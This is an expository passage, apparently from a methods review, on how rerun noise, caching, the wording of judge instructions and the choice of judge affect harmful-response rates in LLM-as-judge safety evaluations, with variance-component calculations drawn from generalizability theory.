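Expert routing may also cause scores to change between runs. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks, called experts. The choice of experts can depend on the other requests in the batch. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) lists batching, expert routing and differences between a provider's machines as likely causes. The study measured the effect but did not establish its cause, because Ayyagari could see only the outputs of hosted models.

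Software that always adds numbers in the same order solves the batching problem but runs more slowly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab's version produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one model, but the amount of text processed per second fell by about 61.5%. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a drop of up to 52% for a later implementation on Llama 3 models. Evaluators who run a judge on their own machines can accept the slower speed, but users of a hosted judge depend on what the provider offers.

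### Reruns of the judge alone

Ayyagari measured how much variation remains in practice. Four hosted judges, all at temperature zero and with fixed model versions, assessed stored answers from ten models on three benchmarks, and each judge repeated the work ten times. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compared each answer with a fixed reference answer and chose a winner or a tie. On MT-Bench, it scored each answer from 1 to 10. All three benchmarks test general helpfulness, not safety.

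Ayyagari defines the flip rate of a comparison as the share of the 45 pairs formed by ten runs in which the verdicts differ, and averages this rate over all comparisons. For MT-Bench, a flip is a change in which of two tested models leads on the same question. In both cases, a change to or from a tie counts as a flip.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
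| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |

The flips were concentrated in a minority of comparisons. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the principal judge, 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons had the same verdict in all ten runs. In the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. This disagreement rate was similar for all four judges (34 to 40%), so the judges differed mainly in how many comparisons had any change in verdict.

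Gemini's ranking of the ten tested models changed little between runs. Its top one, top three and top five contained the same models every time, although two Llama models with almost equal win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (0.396 and 0.393) swapped places in four of the ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranking was less stable. On Arena-Hard, its top three contained different models in at least 51% of the pairs of runs.

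Ayyagari then compared rerun noise with the noise from the choice of prompts by resampling the data 20,000 times. Two neighbours in the ranking counted as unresolved if the higher one kept its lead in fewer than 95% of the resamples. With Gemini as the judge on Arena-Hard, 6 of the 9 neighbouring pairs were unresolved when both prompts and runs varied, 6 when only prompts varied, and 3 when only runs varied. Across all the judges and both benchmarks, adding rerun noise to prompt noise left at most one more pair unresolved. A perfectly repeatable judge would therefore have produced a ranking that was nearly as uncertain.

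In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) found many more changes in individual verdicts. In each of three runs, GPT-4.1, at temperature zero, compared the same stored answers from two models to 500 prompts from a newer version of Arena-Hard. It judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts into a win, a tie or a loss. On average, this outcome changed between two runs for 21.2% of prompts, but the overall scores were close, at 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the changes were into or out of a tie, and the winner reversed on only 2.0% of prompts.

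Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from Yorke comparing two models with almost equal overall scores, which makes close calls common. Each of Yorke's outcomes also combines two judge calls, either of which can change. Yorke suspects that the output format matters most, because the flip rate was only 2.0 to 7.0% when GPT-4.1 gave a verdict without reasoning. Longer explanations do give the output more chances to vary, but format can't explain the whole gap, since Ayyagari's judges also wrote an explanation first. Yorke's study also can't establish whether the steadier format is more accurate, because almost none of the answers had a known correct verdict.

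*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) shows the effect of temperature most clearly. Two small OpenAI judges compared pairs of good answers to 29 questions. The paper's flip rate is the share of runs whose verdict differs from the most common one for that question. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

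Yagubyan ran each question 50 times at temperature 1 but only 10 times at temperature 0, and fewer runs make this measure look slightly better. A judge that chose at random between two answers would average 44% on this measure over 50 runs and 38% over 10. This bias is too small to explain the drop for GPT-4o-mini. A larger problem is that the order of the two answers varied at random between runs in the main experiment, so some flips may reflect position bias instead of random error.

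These flip rates are calculated differently, so they can't be compared directly. If a judge prefers answer A in seven of ten runs and answer B in three, Yagubyan's measure gives 30%. Ayyagari's pairwise measure gives 7 × 3 / 45 = 47%, because 21 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree. Yagubyan's 2.8% would be between 3% and 6% on Ayyagari's measure, which puts GPT-4o-mini close to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### When flips cancel out and when they do not

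In the example of 400 responses with 24 classified as harmful, suppose a rerun of the judge changes 20 verdicts, or 5%. Both runs use the same judge on the same responses, so a change from harmless to harmful is as likely as the reverse. If ten verdicts change in each direction, the second run also has 24 harmful responses and a rate of 6%, but ten of those 24 were classified as harmless in the first run. This matters little to someone who needs only the rate, but a great deal to someone who plans to read the flagged responses or use them as training data.

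The changes will rarely balance exactly. If each is independent, the typical imbalance is the square root of their number, so the rate typically moves by

√(f/n)

where f is the share of verdicts that change and n is the number of items. Here that is √(0.05/400), or 1.1 percentage points. In Yorke's first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, which leaves a net movement of only seven prompts.

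With 40 items instead of 400, the same flip rate moves the harmful-response rate by about 3.5 points. A small set of severe test cases can therefore give noticeably different rates on two runs, even if the judge repeats 95% of its verdicts.

Rerun noise also matters when a decision depends on a limit. Suppose the 400-item evaluation has an average rate of 6% over many runs, and the developer will release the model only if the rate is no higher than 7%. The standard deviation of a single run is about 0.8 points (1.1 divided by √2), so roughly one run in ten would exceed the limit. Rankings can also change when scores barely do. Yorke's three scores for the same model were almost identical, but the model ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 because several neighbours were within about two points of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never changed a verdict in Ayyagari's study, but its top five on Arena-Hard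 differed in at least 36% of pairs of runs because two models were nearly tied for fifth place.

Errors cannot cancel when one positive verdict decides the result for a prompt, as in the earlier case of 392 draws per prompt. Evaluators of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) often use this rule. Suppose the tested model refuses all 50 attempts at a harmful request, but the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each refusal. The chance of recording a success is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. More attempts raise this chance, because a later correct verdict does not undo an earlier false alarm.

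The binomial standard error of 1.2 points from the first section already includes rerun noise if each prompt had one response and one verdict. Adding a separate term for reruns would then count the same noise twice.

### Stored answers that look like consistency

Anand had nine judges score the same material three times each. The requests went through a gateway, a service that forwards them to different model providers, and the gateway stored earlier answers. At first, 99.8% of the repeat calls returned an exact copy of a stored answer instead of a new verdict. The estimated rerun error was therefore zero, and any judge tested this way would have looked perfectly consistent. Anand found the fault from the identifiers logged for every response.

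Partial caching is harder to detect. Ayyagari did not disable caching, so some repeated verdicts may have been copies, and the true flip rates may be higher than measured. If the provider stored more answers for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for the other judges, this would also explain some of the apparent steadiness of that judge's verdicts. Adding a unique meaningless string to each request prevents the reuse of stored answers, but it also changes the prompt slightly, so the measured variation would include the effect of that change on the verdicts.

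The opposite error occurs if a provider updates the model between two runs, because the resulting change in scores looks like random noise. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, guarded against this by having every judge rescore the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection.

Missing verdicts can also distort a rerun. Anand found that some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, returned nothing because the token limit left room only for a score. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of Gemini's verdicts were unreadable because its output reached the token limit before the verdict. If verdicts are missing more often for difficult responses, the remaining ones will look more consistent than the full set would.

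### Different responses from the tested model

Rerunning an evaluation usually produces new responses as well as new scores. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds (starting points for the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku then classified every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

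Larsen counts a prompt as flipped if even one of its 20 responses gets a different label from the rest. By this definition, 18 to 28% of prompts flipped, depending on the model. But these figures combine reruns with changes to the tested model's temperature, which is part of the configuration that the evaluator is measuring. The comparison of five seeds at one temperature is closer to a rerun. In that comparison, 12.6 to 23.6% of prompts flipped at a temperature of 1, and 4.9 to 12.0% flipped at a temperature of 0.

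The seed has no effect at temperature zero, so the remaining flips must have come from numerical differences in the tested model's output or from the judge. Larsen traced at least 9 of the 81 flips for one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to the judge alone. The measured flip rate also depended on which judge was used. On the same responses from Llama 3.1 8B, 27.3% of prompts flipped with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge and 32% with Llama 3.1 70B.

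Much of the instability concerned requests where the right response is debatable. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89.3% of the 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. A high overall flip rate therefore doesn't mean the model was equally unpredictable on the most dangerous requests.

One response can be a poor guide to how a model usually responds to a prompt. At a temperature of 1, one response from Llama 3.1 8B had the same label as the combined result of repeated samples 90.3% of the time, and three responses raised this to about 95%. The full-compliance rate across all prompts varies much less. At that temperature, about 207 of the 876 prompts (23.6%) flipped at least once in five runs. Even if the model were equally likely to comply fully or not on each of these, they would give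 the full-compliance rate a standard deviation of only √(207 × 0.25)/876, or 0.8 percentage points. Prompts that did not flip in those runs but could have would add a little more.

An evaluator who can afford several judge calls per prompt must choose between judging one response repeatedly and generating new responses. With n prompts, k responses to each and m verdicts on each response, the rerun variance of the average is

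V(responses)/(nk) + V(judge)/(nkm)

V(responses) is the variance between responses to the same prompt, and V(judge) is the variance between verdicts on the same response. Suppose they are 0.03 and 0.01 for a set of 400 prompts, and each prompt gets four verdicts. Judging one response four times gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. Judging four responses once each reduces it to 0.5 points for the same number of judge calls, because averaging over several responses reduces both kinds of noise.

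When repeating an evaluation, generating new responses is better than reusing stored ones, unless it takes a lot of time or computation, as when the tested model works for hours on each task. The evaluator still has to judge some stored responses more than once, because only those repeats show how much of the variation in scores comes from the judge.

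## How the wording of the judge's instructions moves safety scores

An evaluator can measure how much a judge's scores depend on the wording of its instruction only by changing that wording. Rerunning the judge repeats the same words, so wording is a separate facet of measurement error. Evaluators usually use one instruction for the whole evaluation, so any strictness that comes from its wording affects every response's score.

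### Rephrasing an instruction without changing the standard

A change in scores after an evaluator rewords the judge's instructions counts as measurement error only if the definition of harm stayed the same. If the evaluator replaces "must not" with "should avoid", the judge ought to pass more responses because the new instructions are more lenient.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, by Weng, Feng and Xie, sets out a test for whether a rewritten rule is equivalent to the original. The rewrite must preserve how binding the rule is, which behaviours it covers, its exceptions, who has to justify the behaviour, the default verdict in unclear cases, and how serious a risk must be to count. Their example is "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." Putting this in the passive voice preserves all of these. They also consider the rule equivalent to a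 version stating that authorised sharing is acceptable and unauthorised sharing is a violation, though a reader could object that the original never says authorised sharing is always acceptable.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tests only small edits to the judge's instructions (typing errors, line breaks and synonyms) and treats a full paraphrase as a new instrument that needs its own test. This is a cautious way to study one fixed instruction, but a second team of evaluators would write its own instructions, and testing small edits doesn't measure how far that team's scores would differ.

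Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report in *JudgeSense* that they withdrew the first version of their test partly because one reworded instruction reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no". A judge that answered both versions correctly therefore appeared to contradict itself. The apparent flip rate was almost the same for every judge, which suggested that the instruction was the cause.

### Twelve instructions for one judge

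Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how far the wording of a judge's instructions can move a harmful-response rate. Six models each answered the 400 harmful requests ("behaviours") in the HarmBench safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the six tested models, then judged the stored responses under 12 instructions. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour.

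Zhang wrote three wordings for each of four types of instruction. Each type either told the judge to check a response claim by claim or asked for one overall assessment, and either gave the judge an expert persona or only stated the task. In the table, the ranges are Zhang's, in percentage points, and the standard deviations are calculated from the published rates.

| Tested model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Range | Largest range within one type | Standard deviation |
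|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 20.1 | 8.8 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 | 6.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 | 4.8 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The range of 20.1 points within one type comes from two instructions that most evaluators would consider interchangeable. Both asked for a claim-by-claim check. DeepSeek V3's rate was 13.3% when the instruction called the judge "an expert in AI safety assessment" and 33.3% when it called the judge "a seasoned content safety specialist".

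Zhang suggests that these personas imply different levels of strictness, but the same pattern appears in the instructions without a persona. DeepSeek V3's rate, averaged over the four types, was 24.3% under the first wordings, 18.6% under the second and 35.8% under the third. The first and third system prompts for the claim-by-claim type without a persona use nearly the same words, yet their rates were 21.1% and 35.1%. The cause may be the accompanying message that presents each request and response. The paper describes this message but does not print it.

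Zhang did not rerun any instruction, so the ranges include some rerun noise. That noise is far too small to explain a 24-point range. If 5% of verdicts changed between identical runs, the scores from twelve such runs on 400 items would typically span about 2.6 points. Rerun noise alone could therefore explain GPT-4.1's range of 2.1 points.

The ranking of the six models varied less across instructions than their rates did. Zhang compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two instructions put every pair of models in the same order and −1 when they reverse every pair. The average τ was 0.89, which means that two instructions disagreed on average about fewer than one of the 15 pairs.

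Some middle ranks did change. Zhang resampled the requests 1,000 times and reports that GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places in 83.6% of the resamples, and Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 67.9%. These percentages overstate the instability, because a resample counted as a swap if even one of the 12 instructions reversed the pair's order. In the published rates, Kimi K2.5 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under only one instruction, so two instructions chosen at random would rank that pair differently 17% of the time.

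The gap between models can change substantially even when their order stays the same. DeepSeek V3 always had a higher rate than GPT-4.1, but the difference ranged from 10.1 to 32.3 points depending on the instruction.

### Most of the movement came from copyright

Zhang also calculated the range for each category of request:

| Category | Requests | Range across 12 instructions (points) |
|---|---|---|
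| Copyright | 100 | 39.6 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 5.4 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 4.3 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 3.5 |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.1 |
| General harm | 22 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0 |

Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so a 39.6-point change there moves the overall rate by about 10 points. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate moved by about 12 points, from 5.7% to 17.6%. On the 300 other requests, the combined range could not have exceeded about 3.5 points. This split is approximate because the published figures aren't fully consistent. The category averages imply an overall rate of 9.4%, but the rates by instruction average 12.2%.

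The definition of harm may explain the concentration. Under it, a response is harmful if it contains actionable information that enables the behaviour, which suits a request for weapon instructions much better than a request for song lyrics. The definition doesn't specify whether a paraphrased passage counts, so small differences in wording could change the judge's verdict. An evaluation limited to weapons or cybercrime would probably show a much smaller wording effect. The zero for harassment is weaker evidence of stability, because the judge found no harmful responses there under any instruction.

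Without gold labels, Zhang could not tell whether 13.3% or 37.5% was closer to the correct rate for DeepSeek V3. The average over all 12 instructions isn't necessarily closer than either, because some instructions may be better than others. In *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a more structured instruction raised one judge's agreement with a reference scorer by 4.8 to 6.5 points, but the gain was smaller for another combination of judge and tested model and reversed on hard tasks. Zhang also collected only one response per request, so models with the closest scores might rank differently with new responses.

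A supplementary experiment used three judges but gave each one different instructions. GLM-5 judged only the third wordings, and it was more lenient on them than Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a harmful-response rate of 14.2% against the 17.0% that Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged on the same wordings in the main experiment. Zhang reports that GLM-5 produced the higher rates, but that comparison uses a rate of 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

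### Separating wording from rerun noise

Weng and colleagues checked that their rewrites were equivalent and measured rerun noise separately. Their judges read records of what AI agents had done, together with a written safety policy, and classified each record as safe or unsafe. The 500 records came from two public collections with human labels. A language model rewrote the policy by changing its grammar, substituting synonyms or moving exceptions to the front. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original, and the researchers used it only if all three agreed that it preserved the six features listed earlier.

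Each judge also assessed every record three times under the original policy at temperature zero. The main result is the excess flip rate:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change under a rewrite − share that change between identical runs

The next table gives excess flip rates for the three kinds of equivalent rewrite. The last column shows the share of verdicts that changed when a lenient policy replaced a strict one, without subtracting noise.

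| Judge | Flips between identical runs | Grammar | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

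The paper's headline figure is 9.1%, for DeepSeek-V3.2 after the exceptions were moved, although Gemini 3 Flash reached 10.4% after a grammatical change. In one case, an agent had republished health information from a public website. DeepSeek-V3.2 rated this safe in all three runs under the original policy and again under the passive-voice version, describing it as ordinary retrieval of public information. After the synonym change, it rated the same record unsafe, citing the website's copyright notice.

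About 8% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts changed under equivalent rewrites of the judge's instructions, but 6.8% changed between identical runs. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves only about one percentage point to attribute to the wording.

Switching from the strict to the lenient policy tested whether the judges followed the policy. Under the strict policy, any sharing of user data was unsafe unless the user had authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient policy, it was unsafe only if there was clear evidence that the user had not authorised the recipient, or if there was significant harm. The switch changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and 515 of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe. An experiment that uses only equivalent rewrites can't test this, because a judge that ignored the policy entirely would pass.

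In Weng and colleagues' experiments, judges responded much more strongly to a switch between strict and lenient policies than to equivalent rewrites, such as reordered clauses. The smallest effect of the policy switch was 32%, while the largest excess flip rate for an equivalent rewrite was 10.4%. These results are inconsistent with their conclusion that judges respond to equivalent rewrites and real policy changes with comparable strength. The conclusion is better supported for milder changes, since softening "must not" to "should avoid" produced excess flip rates between −2.5% and 6.1%, no larger than those from equivalent rewrites.

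### A frontier judge with no excess flips

GPT-5.6-sol, the one frontier model among the judges, showed no excess flips under equivalent rewrites. The paper still rates it "fragile" because 31% of its flips were "unreasonable", meaning that the verdict changed under an equivalent rewrite on a clear record, one where the strict and lenient human labels agree.

GPT-5.6-sol's 31% share of unreasonable flips is weak evidence of a wording effect because it includes rerun noise. Two thirds of the records with clarity labels in this judge's sample were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent, so if flips fell at random, 2/3 × 3/5 = 40% of them would count as unreasonable, which is more than the 31% observed. The figure shows that the judge sometimes changes its verdict on clear cases, but not that the wording caused the change.

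Subtracting rerun noise can also hide a real wording effect. Suppose a judge calls a record unsafe in half of its runs under the original policy and in all of its runs under a rewrite. Two runs under the original differ 50% of the time, and so do a run under the original and a run under the rewrite. The excess flip rate is therefore zero, even though the rewrite doubled the rate of unsafe verdicts. GPT-5.6-sol had fairly high rerun noise, so its result could conceal a small effect. Comparing the average share of unsafe verdicts under each wording would reveal this kind of shift.

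Ambiguity does not explain the excess flips for the four smaller judges, whose excess flip rate was still 2.7% to 6.5% on clear records alone. The ranking of judges also depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest average excess under the original policy, at 1.1%, and the largest under a second, differently structured policy, at 6.1%. An evaluator therefore can't assume a judge that was steady under someone else's policy will be steady under a new one. Weng and colleagues propose publishing these results for each policy on a standard form, the Judge Card.

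Weng and colleagues' percentages are not directly comparable with Zhang's. Zhang changed the text around a fixed definition of harm, while Weng and colleagues rewrote the policy itself. Zhang's figures are also net changes in a rate, so flips in opposite directions cancel out.

### Other tasks and more judges

The rebuilt JudgeSense covers 25 judges but no safety tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave each judge 880 items under two wordings, and repeated identical prompts to measure how much a judge's answers vary when the wording stays the same. A typical pair was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They used a program to check that both wordings allowed the same answers and did not reverse the question, but nobody rated whether the wordings were equivalent.

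The researchers subtracted the agreement between identical runs from the agreement between wordings. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The drop was 5.7 points for checking facts, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, only the drops for coherence and fact-checking clearly exceeded 2 points, the smallest drop the researchers considered meaningful.

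Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale. The loss fell to 7.4 points when Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into high and low. Safety evaluators who use a 0 to 10 harm scale will likely see many small shifts in scores when the wording changes, but only shifts that cross the cut-off affect the harmful-response rate.

Rerun noise can also mask wording effects. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and through agent software that processed items in batches. On coherence, agreement between identical runs fell from 99.8% to 68.4% in the agent software, while the measured effect of rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points. The judge therefore looked less sensitive to wording when it was actually less reliable. For this reason, they don't interpret results where identical runs agree less than 90% of the time.

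Two smaller comparisons changed other things along with the phrasing. Yagubyan tried two instructions with two judges on ten questions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, but one of the instructions also added step-by-step directions. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), one judge gave the same verdict on 275 of 299 conversations (92%) after the instruction was changed to use a different output format and ask for reasoning first. Other judges agreed with that judge on 77% to 90% of conversations, so in that study the choice of judge mattered at least as much as the instruction. Neither comparison subtracted the verdict changes that occur when the same judge is rerun with the same instruction.

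### Rewording the tested model's prompt

Evaluators also worry that capability scores depend on how they phrase questions to the tested model. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 formats and compared automatic scoring rules with a language model judge. They found that much of the apparent sensitivity to phrasing came from rigid scoring.

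On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the automatic method compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the answer options. Accuracy for Gemma 2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% across formats, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when a judge read the written answers instead. For the four models that the researchers scored both ways, the average correlation between model rankings under different formats was 0.30 with the automatic method and 0.92 with the judge.

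A judge was unnecessary on a mathematics test where the automatic rules already recognised equivalent expressions, because rankings were about equally stable with the judge and with the rules (0.96). The improvement on ARC-Challenge therefore came from the judge recognising correct answers in different forms.

These results concern the wording of the tested model's prompt. Hua and colleagues did not vary the judge's wording, and their judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a response matched it. A safety judge usually has no reference answer and must apply a general definition of harm, which leaves more room for the wording of its instructions to affect the score. An evaluator who switches from rigid matching to a judge could remove most of the sensitivity to question format and still have a score that depends on how the judge's instructions are worded.

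Individual answers can also change while the average stays stable. Human annotators checked Gemma 2's responses to 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. All 12 formats led to the same verdict on correctness for only 52% of the questions.

### Range and standard deviation across wordings

Zhang recommends reporting the range of rates across several wordings. A range is easy to understand, but it tends to grow as the evaluator tries more wordings, because each new one can extend it and none can shrink it. The standard deviation does not have this problem:

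s = √(Σ(rⱼ − r̄)² / (k − 1))

Here k is the number of wordings, rⱼ is the rate under wording j, and r̄ is the average of these rates. The table shows the results expected from random subsets of Zhang's 12 instructions for DeepSeek V3. The last column is the square root of the average s² over all subsets of that size.

| Number of wordings | Average range (points) | Typical standard deviation (points) |
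|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 15.7 | 8.8 |
| 6 | 21.5 | 8.8 |
| 12 | 24.2 | 8.8 |

An evaluator who tried three wordings and found a range of 16 points might conclude that the judge was steadier than Zhang's, when the only difference was the number of wordings. The same problem affects Zhang's comparison of the overall range with the range within one type, since the overall range covers 12 wordings and the range within one type covers only three.

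If an evaluator picks one instruction from a population of acceptable ones, the standard deviation of 8.8 points is the standard error that this choice adds to DeepSeek V3's rate in the first section's error calculations. The binomial standard error for a rate of 26% on 400 items is only 2.2 points. Messing estimated a smaller wording component from other safety data, so Zhang's figure should not serve as a default for other evaluations.

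A standard deviation estimated from only a few wordings is imprecise. If rates are normally distributed across wordings, the 95% interval from three wordings runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. With 12 independent wordings, the interval around a standard deviation of 8.8 points would run from 6.2 to 14.9 points. Zhang's 12 wordings were probably not independent, because the third gave DeepSeek V3 the highest rate in all four types, and this would make the real uncertainty larger. Zhang's published interval for the range, 20.4 to 28.7 points, leaves out this uncertainty because it comes from resampling the requests while keeping the same 12 wordings.

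## Dividing the variance among items, wordings and judges

Zhang varied the wording and kept the judge the same, so the standard deviation of 8.8 points for DeepSeek V3 covers only the error from wording. An evaluator may also want to know how much judges differ from one another, or whether rewording affects some judges more than others. The evaluator can use generalizability theory to estimate all three from one set of scores, then predict the error of evaluations that nobody has run yet.

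### A score as a sum of effects

The method is simplest with a crossed design, in which every judge scores every item under every wording. An item is one prompt together with its response. With 100 items, four wordings and three judges, the evaluator collects 1,200 scores. If each judge scored a different batch, a high average from one judge could mean either a strict judge or a worse batch.

In a crossed design, the evaluator can write each score as a sum:

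score = overall average + item + wording + judge + item×wording + item×judge + wording×judge + remainder

Suppose scores on the 0 to 10 harm scale average 2. The response about the former partner scores 3 points above that across all judges and wordings. One judge scores 1 point above average across all responses, and this difference is the judge's severity. The predicted score for this judge on this response is therefore 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. If the judge actually gives it 4.5, averaged over wordings and runs, the item×judge effect is −1.5, meaning that this generally strict judge is lenient on this response. An effect that depends on a particular combination, here of item and judge, is called an interaction. The remainder contains the three-way interaction and the noise between runs.

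Each kind of effect has a variance component, which is its variance across all the items, wordings or judges the evaluator might have used. The theory assumes the effects are independent, so the components add up to the variance of a single score.

The evaluator estimates the components by comparing averages. In a design with only items and judges, the item averages differ partly because the items differ and partly because noise does not fully cancel over a few judges:

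variance of item averages = σ²(item) + σ²(remainder)/number of judges

If the item averages have a variance of 3, the remainder has a variance of 1.5 and there are three judges, the item component is 3 − 1.5/3 = 2.5. Software does the equivalent calculation for larger designs. One run of each combination is not enough to separate run noise from the three-way interaction, so Anand collected three runs of each.

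### Terms that more items do not reduce

A harmful-response rate averages verdicts over nᵢ items, n_w wordings and nⱼ judges. Its variance is

σ²(item)/nᵢ + σ²(wording)/n_w + σ²(judge)/nⱼ + σ²(item×wording)/(nᵢn_w) + σ²(item×judge)/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²(wording×judge)/(n_wnⱼ) + σ²(remainder)/(nᵢn_wnⱼ)

Repeating each combination r times also divides the run noise in the remainder by r. Adding items shrinks every term with nᵢ in it, but not the terms for wording, judge and wording×judge, which only more wordings or more judges can reduce.

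This formula treats wordings and judges as random facets, meaning that others would have served equally well in the study. A facet is fixed if every repetition of the measurement would use the same levels. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had seven language models and two people score 120 essays by learners of Chinese. They treated raters and writing tasks as random, because another exam could use different ones. They treated the two types of task, telling a story and answering an email, as fixed, because every version of the exam includes both.

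Messing treats judges as fixed because evaluators choose them deliberately. A judge's severity then drops out of the standard error, since the evaluator is estimating the average verdict of that particular judge, severity included. This makes the published rate no more accurate. The item×judge term remains in the standard error because the same judge could lean differently on a new set of items.

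An interval that leaves out judge severity is correct for predicting the same judge's scores on more prompts of the same kind, but too narrow for predicting what another team would find with an equally suitable judge.

### A decision study with invented figures

In a decision study, the evaluator puts estimated components into the formula to compare possible designs. The components below are invented, are in squared percentage points, and add up to 564, the variance of a single harmful-or-harmless verdict when the rate is 6%.

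| Component | Invented variance |
|---|---|
| Item | 200 |
| Item×judge | 180 |
| Remainder | 148 |
| Item×wording | 30 |
| Judge (severity) | 4 |
| Wording | 1 |
| Wording×judge | 1 |

With 400 items, one wording and one judge, the terms that depend on items add up to 558/400 = 1.4. The other three contribute 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The total is 7.4, and its square root, the standard error, is 2.7 percentage points. Treating the judge as fixed removes the 4 and lowers the standard error to 1.8.

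| Items | Wordings | Judges | Verdicts | Standard error, judges random | Standard error, judges fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 400 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 4,000 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 133 | 1 | 3 | 399 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 1 | 3 | 1,200 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 400 | 3 | 3 | 3,600 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Differences in judge severity make up less than 1% of the variance in a single verdict, but they are the main reason that using ten times as many items barely reduces the error when judges are treated as a random sample. Using three wordings and three judges gives a much smaller error with fewer verdicts.

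With a budget of 400 verdicts, having three judges score the same 133 items is better than having one judge score 400 items if the evaluator treats judges as random, but worse if the evaluator treats them as fixed. That choice depends on whether the evaluator wants the result to hold for other judges, so data cannot settle it.

In practice, the variance components are estimated from a pilot study, and small pilots give rough estimates. Messing used 30 items and three wordings from a larger dataset on political ideology to predict the variance of the full design. The prediction was within 5.8% for verdicts on pairs of responses but 25.5% too low for ratings from 1 to 5. The components still ranked in the same order in the subset as in the full data. A pilot on new items would probably be somewhat less accurate.

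### Why ordinary intervals fail as items are added

An evaluator with one judge and one wording can measure only the variation between items. In the invented example with 400 items, the ordinary standard error is √1.4 = 1.2 points, but the standard error including variation between wordings and judges is 2.7. If the errors are normally distributed, an ordinary 95% interval contains the average over all suitable judges and wordings only 61% of the time. This coverage falls from 83% with 100 items to 23% with 4,000.

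More items narrow the interval, but its centre stays typically √6 = 2.4 points away from the average over all judges and wordings.

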